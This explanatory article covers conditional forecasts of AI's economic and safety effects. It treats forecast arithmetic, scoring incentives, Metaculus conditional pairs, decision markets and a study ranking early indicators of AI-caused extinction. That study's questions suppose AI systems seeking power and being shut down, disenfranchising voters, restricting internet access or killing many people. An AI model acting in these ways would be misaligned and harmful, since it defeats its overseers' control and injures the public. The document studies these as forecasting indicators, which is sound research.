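# Conditional Forecasts of AI's Effects: What Forecasters Expect if AI Reaches a Given Capability

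## What is a conditional forecast of AI's effects, and why ask for one?

A conditional forecast predicts an outcome assuming that a stated condition holds. An example is "If it rains on Saturday, there is a 30% chance that the match goes ahead." In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), the condition is usually that AI has reached a given capability, often by a given date. The outcome is what then happens to economic growth, jobs, AI research itself or human safety. Economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters now answer such questions in surveys.

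The method addresses a problem with ordinary forecasts. Anyone who predicts how fast the American economy will grow in 2050 combines a belief about how capable AI will be by then with a belief about what capable AI does to an economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, call such predictions "joint forecasts" because they concern both AI's capabilities and its diffusion (its spread through the economy). The resulting number doesn't show which beliefs produced it. Two people can both predict 3% growth, one because she expects very capable AI but a slow-growing economy, the other because he doubts that AI will become that capable, though he thinks it would transform the economy if it did.

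Some economists actually hold views like the first. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4–5%. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15%. A survey that asked all three only how fast AI will improve might find little difference between their answers.

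### The terms

An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including the forecaster's uncertainty about how far AI will advance. If a forecaster gives advanced AI a one-in-ten chance, their forecast should already include a tenth of the effect they would expect it to have if it arrived.

The milestone is the AI capability that serves as the condition, usually with a date. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on questions whose milestone was AI matching top human researchers on various tasks in AI research and development by 2027. Karger and colleagues instead described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked for forecasts under each. A scenario probability is the chance a forecaster gives to one of several such mutually exclusive levels of progress.

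A milestone has to describe what AI can do without specifying how it affects the world. Some writers define "transformative AI" as AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If forecasters were asked how AI would affect the economy after reaching that milestone, the question would already assume part of the answer. Karger and colleagues therefore told their forecasters that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or difficulty fitting AI into existing work could delay its use.

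A person's timeline for a milestone is the probability they assign to its arrival by each date, perhaps 10% by 2028 and 40% by 2035. A question about arrival "by 2030" covers one point on that timeline. A capability and its effects have separate timelines. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is used in widespread products, and when it measurably changes society. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so that delay is a poor guide to how long AI's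 effects will take, but they may still lag behind the capability.

Takeoff is how fast AI capabilities, and the changes they cause, grow once AI has reached a milestone. Sarma and colleagues describe two ways to measure it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff by his measure lasts minutes to days, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, measures economic growth. In his slow takeoff, output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which would still be extremely fast by historical standards. The two measures can give different results if AI improves quickly inside a laboratory before anyone outside can use it. A short timeline also doesn't imply a fast takeoff, since someone may expect human-level AI within three years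 and slow progress after that.

Many of the studies question superforecasters as well as specialists. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency; others did well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The case for asking them is that specialists often know a great deal but express it badly in numbers. Molly (2025) argues in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* that shallow information expressed well beats deep information expressed poorly. Sarma and colleagues caution that accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to unprecedented events, such as the arrival of advanced AI.

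### The arithmetic

Conditional and unconditional forecasts are not free to take any values they like. Take a set of scenarios S₁, S₂ and so on, of which exactly one will come true. The law of total probability then gives the chance of any event Y:

P(Y) = Σ P(Sᵢ) × P(Y | Sᵢ)

Here P(Y | Sᵢ) is the probability of Y given scenario Sᵢ, and Σ means "add up over all the scenarios". The overall probability of Y is the sum of its probabilities in each scenario, each weighted by how likely that scenario is.

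Molly gives an example of an expert who first puts the chance of an event at 10%. The expert then estimates how likely a related development is, and how likely the event would be with and without it. Combining these estimates gives 13%. For example, if the development had a 20% chance, and the event were 45% likely with it and 5% likely without it, the event's overall chance would be 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.13. The expert now has two answers to the same question and has to work out which to believe.

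For a quantity such as growth, the same rule holds for averages:

E[Y] = Σ P(Sᵢ) × E[Y | Sᵢ]

E[Y] is the expected value of Y, its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The rule is exact for means but can fail for medians, which many surveys collect instead. Since the unconditional forecast is a weighted average of the conditional ones, it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), in which the forecasting platform Metaculus announced a new type of question, gives a simple example. Users gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it did not. A consistent overall forecast for Alphabet had to lie between 44% and 56%, whatever users thought of Bing's prospects.

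Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Karl, both expect growth of 3% in 2050. They also agree that growth would be 2% if AI never reached a certain milestone.

| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the milestone | 80% | 10% |
| Growth with the milestone | 3.25% | 12% |
| Growth without it | 2% | 2% |
| Unconditional forecast | 3% | 3% |

Ruth thinks the milestone has an 80% chance of happening and would raise growth from 2% to 3.25%, so her forecast is 0.8 × 3.25% + 0.2 × 2% = 3%. Karl thinks it has only a 10% chance but would raise growth from 2% to 12%, so his forecast is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%. Both forecasts are 1 percentage point above the 2% baseline, because the chance of the milestone times the extra growth it would bring is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 for Ruth and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for Karl. A 50% chance of 2 extra points, or a 5% chance of 20, would give the same result. Even when the baseline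 is known, readers can work out only this product from an unconditional forecast, not how likely the forecaster thinks the milestone is or how large an effect they expect.

New information could easily end their agreement. If AI reached the milestone, Ruth would expect growth of 3.25% and Karl 12%. If Karl adopted only Ruth's timeline, his forecast would rise from 3% to 10%. If he adopted only her view of the effect, it would fall to about 2.1%.

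A forecaster's unconditional forecast and the chance they give the milestone are not enough to work out their conditional forecast, so someone has to ask for it directly. Two people may both expect 3% growth and both give the milestone a 25% chance, while one expects 3% with or without the milestone and the other expects 6% with it and 2% without it. Metaculus makes the same point about Bing and Alphabet, noting that forecasters can give the same forecasts for both events but have very different ideas of how the two are related. Even with a conditional forecast, the milestone would not necessarily cause the difference between growth with it and growth without it.

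A conditional forecast also differs from a scenario in an economic model. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) feed assumed paths of AI capability into a set of equations to obtain paths for GDP, wages and unemployment. Those results follow from the equations, and nobody has to judge how likely the assumed path is. A forecaster who assumes the same capability also has to allow for whatever the equations leave out, such as a war or a new law, and for the chance that the equations are wrong.

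### What the questions are about

These studies cover growth and jobs, the pace of AI progress, and catastrophe. Karger and colleagues asked about GDP, productivity, the share of adults who have or want work, and the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households. METR asked how likely AI progress is to speed up more than threefold once AI matches top researchers. The final question in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

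The same event can be the outcome of one question and the condition of the next. METR first asked forecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was. It then asked them to suppose the acceleration had happened, and to forecast disasters on the scale of Covid-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. Linking questions this way lets a reader see at which step two people disagree.

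### What the answers are for

Finding that link is the use that researchers mention most. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows the benefit with a case in which the links were already explicit. Two papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, use the same formula to forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They reach very different conclusions because they put different numbers into the formula, and a reader can see which numbers differ. Most people give no formula for their expectations about AI, so researchers use conditional questions to try to find the assumptions behind them.

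The source of a disagreement determines which evidence would help resolve it. If two people give the same conditional forecasts but different scenario probabilities, evidence about the speed of AI progress should bring their views closer. If their conditional forecasts differ, they could agree on every benchmark result for the next five years and still disagree about growth, so they would do better to study how quickly firms adopt new tools. The economist Tom Cunningham holds that people differ mainly over AI capabilities, while Karger and colleagues hold that they differ mainly over the effects.

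Conditional forecasts also help people plan for a case they think unlikely. Karl's unconditional forecast of 3% growth is an average of two scenarios, one with 2% growth and one with 12%, so a finance ministry that planned for 3% would be preparing for something he doesn't expect. It would do better to plan for 2% and keep a second plan for 12%. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one improbable, because so much would depend on the response. A sceptic can take part in such planning without conceding anything about timelines, by saying what she would expect if she turned out to be wrong.

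A government can use a forecast conditional on a capability to learn what it may face, but it will learn little about whether anything it does would help. For that, the condition has to be a choice, such as a level of investment or a diplomatic strategy, as Sarma and colleagues urge.

The last use of conditional forecasts is to decide what to monitor. Because no one can wait until 2100 to learn whether AI causes extinction by then, McCaslin and colleagues looked for earlier events that would change a forecaster's mind about it. METR started instead with tests that can measure how well an AI system does research tasks. Experts disagree about what a high score would mean for the world, so METR asked for forecasts conditional on several hypothetical scores. Sarma and colleagues want governments to name in advance the observations that would make them revise their plans. Their examples include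 an AI system that can complete a software project of several weeks on its own and AI doing more than half of AI research.

How closely a forecaster should watch for a milestone depends on how much it could change their forecast. Ruth's forecast can only rise from 3% to 3.25% or fall to 2%, so she learns little about growth by watching AI laboratories. Karl will probably end up at 2% too, but he has a one-in-ten chance of ending up at 12%, and he would want to know that early.

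## How are conditional questions written and scored?

The writer of a conditional question must first define the AI milestone it depends on. The wording determines what a forecaster's answer means and whether anyone can check it later.

### Writing the condition

The simplest milestone is a yes/no event, such as an AI system passing a named test by 2030. The two branches cover every possibility, but "no" includes both a near miss and a decade of stagnation, so a forecaster has to average over very different worlds. A set of scenarios divides the range more finely, though the real world may match none of them well. Karger and colleagues defined three scenarios by progress in research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics, which need not advance together. For example, AI might write prize-winning novels while robots still struggled to load a dishwasher. Their forecasters therefore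 had to judge which scenario would fit best overall. One scenario always fits best, so the set covers every outcome, but a world classed as "rapid" may lack some of the features in that scenario's description. METR's pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters used hypothetical test scores instead.

A deadline for the milestone ensures that the question ends. Without one, the condition could never be judged unmet, because AI might still reach the milestone later. Metaculus annuls questions that have no clear way of resolving as No, partly because shrewd users would learn to lean towards Yes. An undated condition does let researchers ask about the five years after the milestone, but the economy in 2028 would differ from the economy in 2060, so a forecaster's answer still depends on when she expects the milestone. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem with Covid-19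 policies in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They asked about mask mandates imposed immediately, because a question about a mandate a year ahead would make forecasters consider every state the pandemic might have reached by then.

The date in a condition can also be a poor match for the period the question asks about. The scenarios in the 2026 economic survey describe AI at the end of 2030, but one of its growth questions covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030, before the milestone. The other covers 2045 to 2050, when AI that was slow in 2030 has had many years to catch up. Someone who expects it to catch up should give similar growth forecasts for those years in all three scenarios, even if she thinks advanced AI would transform the economy.

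Question writers must also choose whether the condition describes AI's capability or its adoption. Karger and colleagues chose capability. An AI system had to do a task at a computing cost no higher than the pay of a suitable human professional for the same time, and about as reliably as people who do the task for a living. Without the cost test, a laboratory demonstration at a million dollars a task would count. Adoption is often easier to measure. For instance, anyone can look up whether Bing has reached a 5% market share, the condition in Metaculus's example. But a condition that firms already use AI for half their work assumes an answer to one of the questions economists and AI researchers disagree about.

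Someone then has to decide whether the milestone has been reached. A measured threshold leaves little room for dispute, as long as the measure is still available and everyone understands it the same way. Metaculus could not properly resolve a question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", because researchers define the word differently. It also could not properly resolve a question about the price of ransomware kits, because Microsoft stopped publishing the figure. Even with an exact threshold, AI could pass the test without having the broader ability the test was meant to detect.

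A panel of experts can weigh all the relevant evidence, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgment as well as the technology. Karger and colleagues asked for the chance that each scenario would be the one an imagined panel chose most often at the end of 2030. A forecaster who knew exactly what AI would be able to do might still give a scenario a 60% chance, because she was unsure which one the experts would choose. For the growth questions, however, she had to assume that the scenario itself had occurred. Her scenario probabilities and conditional forecasts therefore refer to slightly different events.

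Small changes in the wording of a panel question can change what the answers measure. An earlier survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, and the average expert answer for rapid progress was 22.3%. This is a predicted share of votes, which differs from the probability that "rapid" wins the vote. Someone certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate" would answer 30% for "rapid", yet give it no chance of winning. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on LEAP, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, after an error over this kind of framing, as readers noted in the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

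### Choosing what to ask for

Even a researcher interested only in rapid progress has reason to ask about every branch. A forecast of 4% growth with the milestone means little unless the reader knows what the same person expects without it. Asking about every branch also lets researchers catch an unconditional forecast that lies outside the range of the conditional ones and return it to the forecaster. The drawback is a longer survey. The economic survey took people eight hours on average, and its GDP question asked for 16 separate numbers.

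Conditional questions can ask for a probability or a median. A probability is easy to score but requires a yes/no outcome. If the outcome is growth above 5%, then growth of 4.9% counts the same as a recession. A median requires only one number but doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks extreme outcomes are. Two forecasters can both give a median of 3% growth while only one sees a real chance of 15%.

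Quantiles can show how uncertain a forecaster is. A 90th percentile of 7% for GDP growth means she sees a 10% chance that growth will exceed 7%. Karger and colleagues asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of GDP growth in the unconditional and rapid cases, but asked for only the median in the slow and moderate ones. This saved time, but readers can't reconstruct a forecaster's overall uncertainty from her three scenario forecasts, because two of them include only a median.

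Each form needs its own scoring rule. For a 90th percentile, a suitable penalty is 0.9 for every point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for every point by which it falls short. A forecaster then minimizes her expected penalty by naming a value that she thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. For a median, the two rates are equal.

### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus builds each conditional question from two ordinary ones, a "parent" (the condition) and a "child" (the outcome). Users forecast the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves yes (IF YES) and once assuming it resolves no (IF NO). When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose condition wasn't met. It scores the other like any yes/no question once the child resolves.

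In its own example, the parent question is "Will it rain today?" and the child question is "Will it rain tomorrow?" Suppose it rains today and stays dry tomorrow. The IF NO forecast is not scored, and the IF YES forecast resolves as No. A user who put 90% on IF YES scores badly, even if her IF NO forecast was sensible. The parent and child must already exist as separate questions, so users can also forecast each one unconditionally, and anyone can compare those forecasts with the conditional ones.

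At first, Metaculus required both the parent and child questions to have yes/no answers. In its later version, the parent must still be yes/no, but the child's answer can be a number or a date, and users enter a full probability distribution for each branch. One suggested pair was about when people will reach Mars if SpaceX reaches orbit and if it doesn't. For AI, this format lets forecasters predict how fast the economy will grow after a milestone, rather than only whether growth will pass a given threshold.

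The platform also hosts McCaslin and colleagues' extinction question, paired with each of four nearer-term indicators. The series opened in August 2024 and ends in July 2100, so most of today's users won't live to see their scores. The extinction question resolves Yes only if fewer than 5,000 people are left, in which case few if any forecasters would be alive to receive a score.

### Bets that are called off

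A market can obtain a conditional probability by giving refunds. Imagine a contract that pays $1 if growth exceeds 5%, with the price refunded if AI misses the milestone. If a trader thinks that growth above 5% has probability p given the milestone M, and the contract costs x dollars, her expected profit is

P(M) × (p − x)

The profit is positive whenever p is greater than x, however likely the milestone is, so she can decide whether to buy without any view on timelines. Trading should push the price towards the market's estimate of p. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) traces this bet to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated a conditional statement as true, false or, if the condition fails, void.

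In *Policy Markets* (1996), the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such bets to advise on policy. One market would price the chance of war if Bill Clinton won re-election, and another would price it if he lost. Hanson also found a way to avoid the refunds. Traders could buy one asset that pays $1 if Clinton wins and war follows, and another that pays $1 if he wins and it doesn't. Together, the two pay $1 if he wins. If the first costs 6 cents and the pair costs 20 cents, the implied chance of war if Clinton wins is 6/20, or 30%.

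Without such markets, observers have to infer conditional probabilities from ordinary prices. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) does this for a scandal that raised the chance that Graham Platner would leave a Senate race in Maine from 9% to 96%. The Democrats' chance of winning rose by 9 points on the same day. Dividing that by the 0.87 rise in the probability of his departure suggests that his leaving improved their chance by about 10 points. This estimate assumes that the scandal affected the party only through Platner's departure. A similar assumption would rarely hold for AI news, since a breakthrough that brings a milestone closer may also change what people expect to follow it. Refund markets would avoid this inference, but the post estimates that their widespread use is decades away. Even their prices are only conditional probabilities,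 which, as *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* warns, need not show what the condition would cause.

### What a careless answer costs

The usual score for a probability is quadratic, and forecasters often call it the Brier score. If someone reports q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it doesn't. A conditional question applies this penalty only if the milestone occurs. For a forecaster who believes the true conditional probability is p, the expected penalty is

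P(M) × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = P(M) × [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²]

The forecaster's report doesn't affect p(1 − p), which reflects her uncertainty about the outcome. Reporting q when she believes p therefore adds P(M)(q − p)² to her expected penalty. This addition is smallest when q equals p, so she still does best by reporting what she believes, however unlikely the milestone is.

Forecasters gain less from honesty and care when the milestone is less likely. If the milestone is certain, an error of 0.2 adds an expected penalty of 0.2² = 0.04. If it has a 10% chance, the same error adds only 0.004. At $1,000 per point of penalty, the error costs an average of $4 instead of $40, and few people would spend an evening on research to save $4.

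The size of this incentive depends on how likely the forecaster thinks the milestone is. Suppose Ruth and Karl each have to give the chance that growth will exceed 5% if AI reaches the milestone. Ruth thinks the milestone has an 80% chance, so an error of 0.2 adds 0.032 to her expected penalty. Karl gives it 10%, so the same error adds only 0.004 to his. Yet Karl expects the milestone to have much larger effects than Ruth does, and a finance ministry would most like to rely on his answer. If he also had to answer the IF NO branch, an error of 0.2 there would add 0.036, nine times as much, so if he cared only about his score, he would spend his time on the world without advanced AI.

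A long wait makes this worse. If people value a reward 5% less for each year they have to wait, a score due in 20 years keeps only 36% of its value, and Karl's 0.004 shrinks to about 0.0014. Asking more questions doesn't help much, because a hundred questions that share one milestone will all go unscored if AI doesn't reach it, and nobody will learn from them which forecasters were accurate.

An organiser could in principle cancel the factor P(M) by scaling up the penalty, making it ten times larger when the milestone has a 10% chance. A similar correction works in decision markets, where conditional forecasts guide a choice between actions. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a score that gives a forecaster the same expected payoff as a separate, properly scored market for each action. It relies on the decision maker choosing partly at random, with probabilities she sets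 herself. Nobody sets the probability of an AI milestone, and forecasters disagree widely about it, so the organiser has no agreed probability to use in scaling the penalty.

### Substitutes for scoring

Researchers can pay for effort instead. Karger and colleagues paid economists and AI experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours, and offered ten $500 prizes for the best written reasons. The prizes came to about $34 for each of the 147 experts who completed the survey, so most of the money rewarded time. Prizes for reasoning give people a motive to think about unlikely scenarios, and they leave a record that others can criticise. But judges can be impressed by an excellent argument for a forecast that is badly wrong.

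The other substitute is reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group and earns more the closer she comes. Whatever the value of P(M), the organisers can score every branch as soon as that group has answered, without waiting for the outcome.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, less than a month ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second could win prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that nobody would score them. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both beat the third. On another measure, which used all five percentiles that people gave,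 the second group did slightly worse than the first. That measure is a poor guide because it penalised each percentile by its squared distance from the outcome, which favours people who bunch their percentiles together.

The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than the problem the method is meant to solve. The superforecasters in the study were competing for accuracy prizes, so people who tried to match them were predicting forecasts that would be scored against real outcomes. On a question about growth after a milestone that may never be reached, both groups would only be trying to predict each other's forecasts.

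Rewarding forecasters only for agreeing doesn't guarantee that they will work hard. Three forecasters estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century can all say zero and collect the prize. This strategy fails if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the research and expects careful research to lead to the same answer. Forecasters may also cheat by coordinating with a friend in the other group, or ignore evidence that they think the others have missed. Large teams reduce this last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is about 0.5%.

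Real disagreement is harder to deal with, because these scores reward forecasters for matching another group's answer. If Karl expects 12% growth after the milestone but thinks the other group will say 4%, his best answer is 4%. He doesn't have to think the others are biased, only that they disagree with him, so the problem remains even if forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends using such scores alongside ordinary accuracy scores, so that some of the incentives still depend on what happens. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) finds a similar limit in markets that settle without an observed outcome, which reward truthful answers only if the participants share a common prior, meaning the same beliefs before they see any private evidence. People come to questions about advanced AI with very different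 priors, and rewarding them for matching one another could hide the disagreements that researchers are trying to find.

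## How do researchers find the milestones that matter most?

Forecasting platforms host hundreds of questions about AI, but the answer to a popular question may not change anyone's view of what AI will eventually do. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find questions whose answers would change people's views. McCaslin and colleagues asked experts which earlier events would most change their estimate of the probability that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They call the result a conditional tree, a set of dated questions that branch towards the final one. Most of the forecasts reflect what people believed in July 2023.

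### From interview to tree

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. They wanted a range of views about how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. But they recruited through their funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction from AI above 10%. They also interviewed three superforecasters to represent people who put it lower.

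Each interview lasted about an hour. The expert first gave a probability for the final question, which was about extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise that probability a lot. The expert chose the best one and said what the probability of extinction would become if it happened. The expert then assumed it had happened and repeated the exercise for 2050 and 2070. Experts with short timelines found these dates too late, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own. They also offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Even so, experts tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events rather than duller, more likely ones.

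A separate team turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. One expert had imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of some important part of life, for example by blacklisting them. The resulting question, which the study calls "administrative disempowerment", is answered yes if any one of five events happens by 2030. In one, AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. In another, AI systems restrict internet access for more than 10% of a country's population for at least three months.

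The expert had also specified that society would respond badly, but the finished question leaves this out, even though a scandal that led to strict new laws might make extinction less likely. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked why the experts expected such an event to raise the risk when it might alarm governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that these experts might not expect this kind of harm to provoke a strong response.

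The researchers then narrowed down the 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts well ranked the questions as they thought those experts would. The researchers kept 11 questions from the interviews and added two popular ones from Metaculus. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, while 11 experts, who had less time, each answered three or six chosen at random. A later survey of the superforecasters covered two more interview questions and eight more from forecasting platforms.

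### Measuring how informative a question is

For each indicator, people estimated the probability of extinction, the probability of the indicator, and the probability of extinction if the indicator occurred. McCaslin and colleagues combined these into a "value of information", which measures how much a person expects to learn about the risk of extinction by finding out whether the indicator occurred.

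Write U for extinction and C for the indicator. The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability, p, is from another, q:

D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. The value of information is the divergence between the person's new and old probabilities of extinction, averaged over the indicator's two possible answers:

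VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

The survey omitted P(U|not C) because it can be calculated from the other three numbers using the law of total probability. The institute's software package, *voivod*, has a separate function for surveys that collect all four.

Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction has a 10% chance of happening and an indicator has a 20% chance of occurring. If the indicator occurred, she would raise her extinction estimate to 30%. Her estimate if it doesn't occur must then be (0.10 − 0.2 × 0.30)/0.8 = 5%. She has a 20% chance of moving up by 20 percentage points and an 80% chance of moving down by 5, so the expected size of her shift is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. Using base-2 logarithms, the value of information is 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.064 bits.

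Few readers will know whether 0.064 bits is a lot. The study therefore divides it by the most that anyone with the same starting estimate could learn, which is what she would gain by finding out for certain whether extinction will happen. This maximum is the entropy of U:

H(U) = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

The maximum for a 10% estimate is 0.469 bits, so the indicator would give her 13.6% of that. The study reports all its results as percentages of the maximum.

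Now compare a second indicator, which would raise her estimate all the way to 90% but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring.

| | First indicator | Second indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction now | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of the indicator | 20% | 0.1% |
| Extinction if it occurs | 30% | 90% |
| Extinction if it doesn't | 5% | 9.92% |
| Expected size of shift | 8 points | 0.16 points |
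| Share of maximum information | 13.6% | 0.5% |

The second indicator has a much more dramatic conditional forecast, but it almost certainly won't occur, and she will then learn almost nothing. An indicator that is almost certain to occur has the same weakness. If she gave it a 99% chance, its occurrence could raise her estimate of extinction from 10% to at most 10.1%, because her probability of extinction given the indicator can't exceed P(U)/P(C).

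An unlikely indicator can still score well if the final outcome is even less likely. One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1% and administrative disempowerment at 0.5%, but gave extinction a 10% chance if the disempowerment happened. The expected shift is only about 0.1 percentage points, yet the indicator scored 25% of the maximum. By these numbers, half of the extinction risk lies in the 0.5% of futures in which the indicator occurs. In the table's second example, less than a hundredth of the risk lies in the rare futures in which the indicator occurs.

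The formula does not account for when an indicator is settled. An indicator that will be settled in 2070 scores as well as one settled in 2030 if the probabilities are the same, although the earlier one would give a government 40 more years to act. The score also depends entirely on the forecaster's beliefs, so someone who is wrong about what leads to extinction will give high scores to the wrong indicators.

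### What people rated as informative

The table gives average scores for several of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum. "Aligned" AI reliably does what its developers intend, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do a very wide range of intellectual work.

| Indicator | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
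| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI spending, hard alignment, little political attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
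| AI matches graduate students in a general test (from Metaculus) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Most of these scores are low. The superforecasters would learn, on average, about a sixteenth of what there is to learn about extinction from even their top-rated question.

Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated scored higher than all ten of the popular platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from platforms. If the two kinds were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in forty. For later dates, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions and raters that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

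The comparison gave the interviews one advantage. The researchers filtered the interview questions mainly for informativeness, partly using quick ratings from the same superforecasters, but picked the platform questions for popularity. People often forecast a question because they care about the event itself, as with a presidential election. The result shows that popularity is a poor guide to informativeness, but a platform that looked for informative questions might do as well as the interviews, at lower cost.

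The interviews also covered subjects that platform users had neglected. Questions about harm from AI made up 20% of the interview set and 7% of the platform set, and questions about alignment made up 20% and 12%. One of the researchers compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the platform questions and found only two that an existing question fully or mostly covered. This was one person's judgment, and that person had helped run the interviews.

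The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant, and the top of the ranking depends on one superforecaster, whose 25% score accounts for most of the 3.55% average for administrative disempowerment. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Leaving out that one score would cut the average for interview questions due by 2030 from about 1.2% to 0.8%. That is still several times the platform average of 0.12%, so the main comparison holds without it.

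People's ratings were also unstable. For questions due by 2030, scores from the one-minute round had almost no correlation (0.03) with the same people's scores two months later. Everyone rated the question about deep learning revenue as worthless in the one-minute round, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. The person who gave administrative disempowerment 25% had earlier given it 1.8%. Some of the change may reflect more careful thought, since people spent about 20 times as long on each question in the main survey.

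### Where experts and superforecasters differed

The experts put the chance of extinction at 16.8% on average and the superforecasters at 0.25%. Both groups found some questions about concrete harm informative, but only the experts gave much weight to whether anyone had built aligned AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also found that the most informative questions for sceptical forecasters were fairly different from those for concerned forecasters.

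These differences could come from professional knowledge, forecasting skill or starting estimates of risk. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because every expert was relatively worried and every superforecaster was relatively sceptical. Including worried superforecasters or sceptical AI researchers would have helped to separate them.

The experts also expected to learn much more from later events. For them, questions due between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for questions due by 2030. This was one of the few statistically significant differences. The superforecasters' averages for the interview questions were much closer, at 1.5% and 1.2%. If the experts' answers are a fair guide, they should expect their views about extinction to be roughly the same in 2030 as in 2023, however the survey's indicators turn out.

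### Putting the questions together

Separate ratings aren't enough to build a tree, because indicators overlap. An AI system that kills a million people will probably also have sought power, so someone who already knows about the deaths learns less from the attempted shutdown. In early 2024 the researchers took four of the superforecasters' top questions and listed all 16 combinations of yes and no answers. Seven superforecasters estimated how likely each combination was, and how likely extinction would be if it occurred.

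Their average estimate of the probability of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four indicators occurred and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. The starting level was 0.94%, up from 0.25% the year before, mainly because one person had moved from 1% to 4.2%. That person may have responded to events in the months between, or may have reconsidered while working through the scenarios. The experts did not do this exercise, and the study's diagram of their views only places three separately rated questions side by side.

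### What has resolved since

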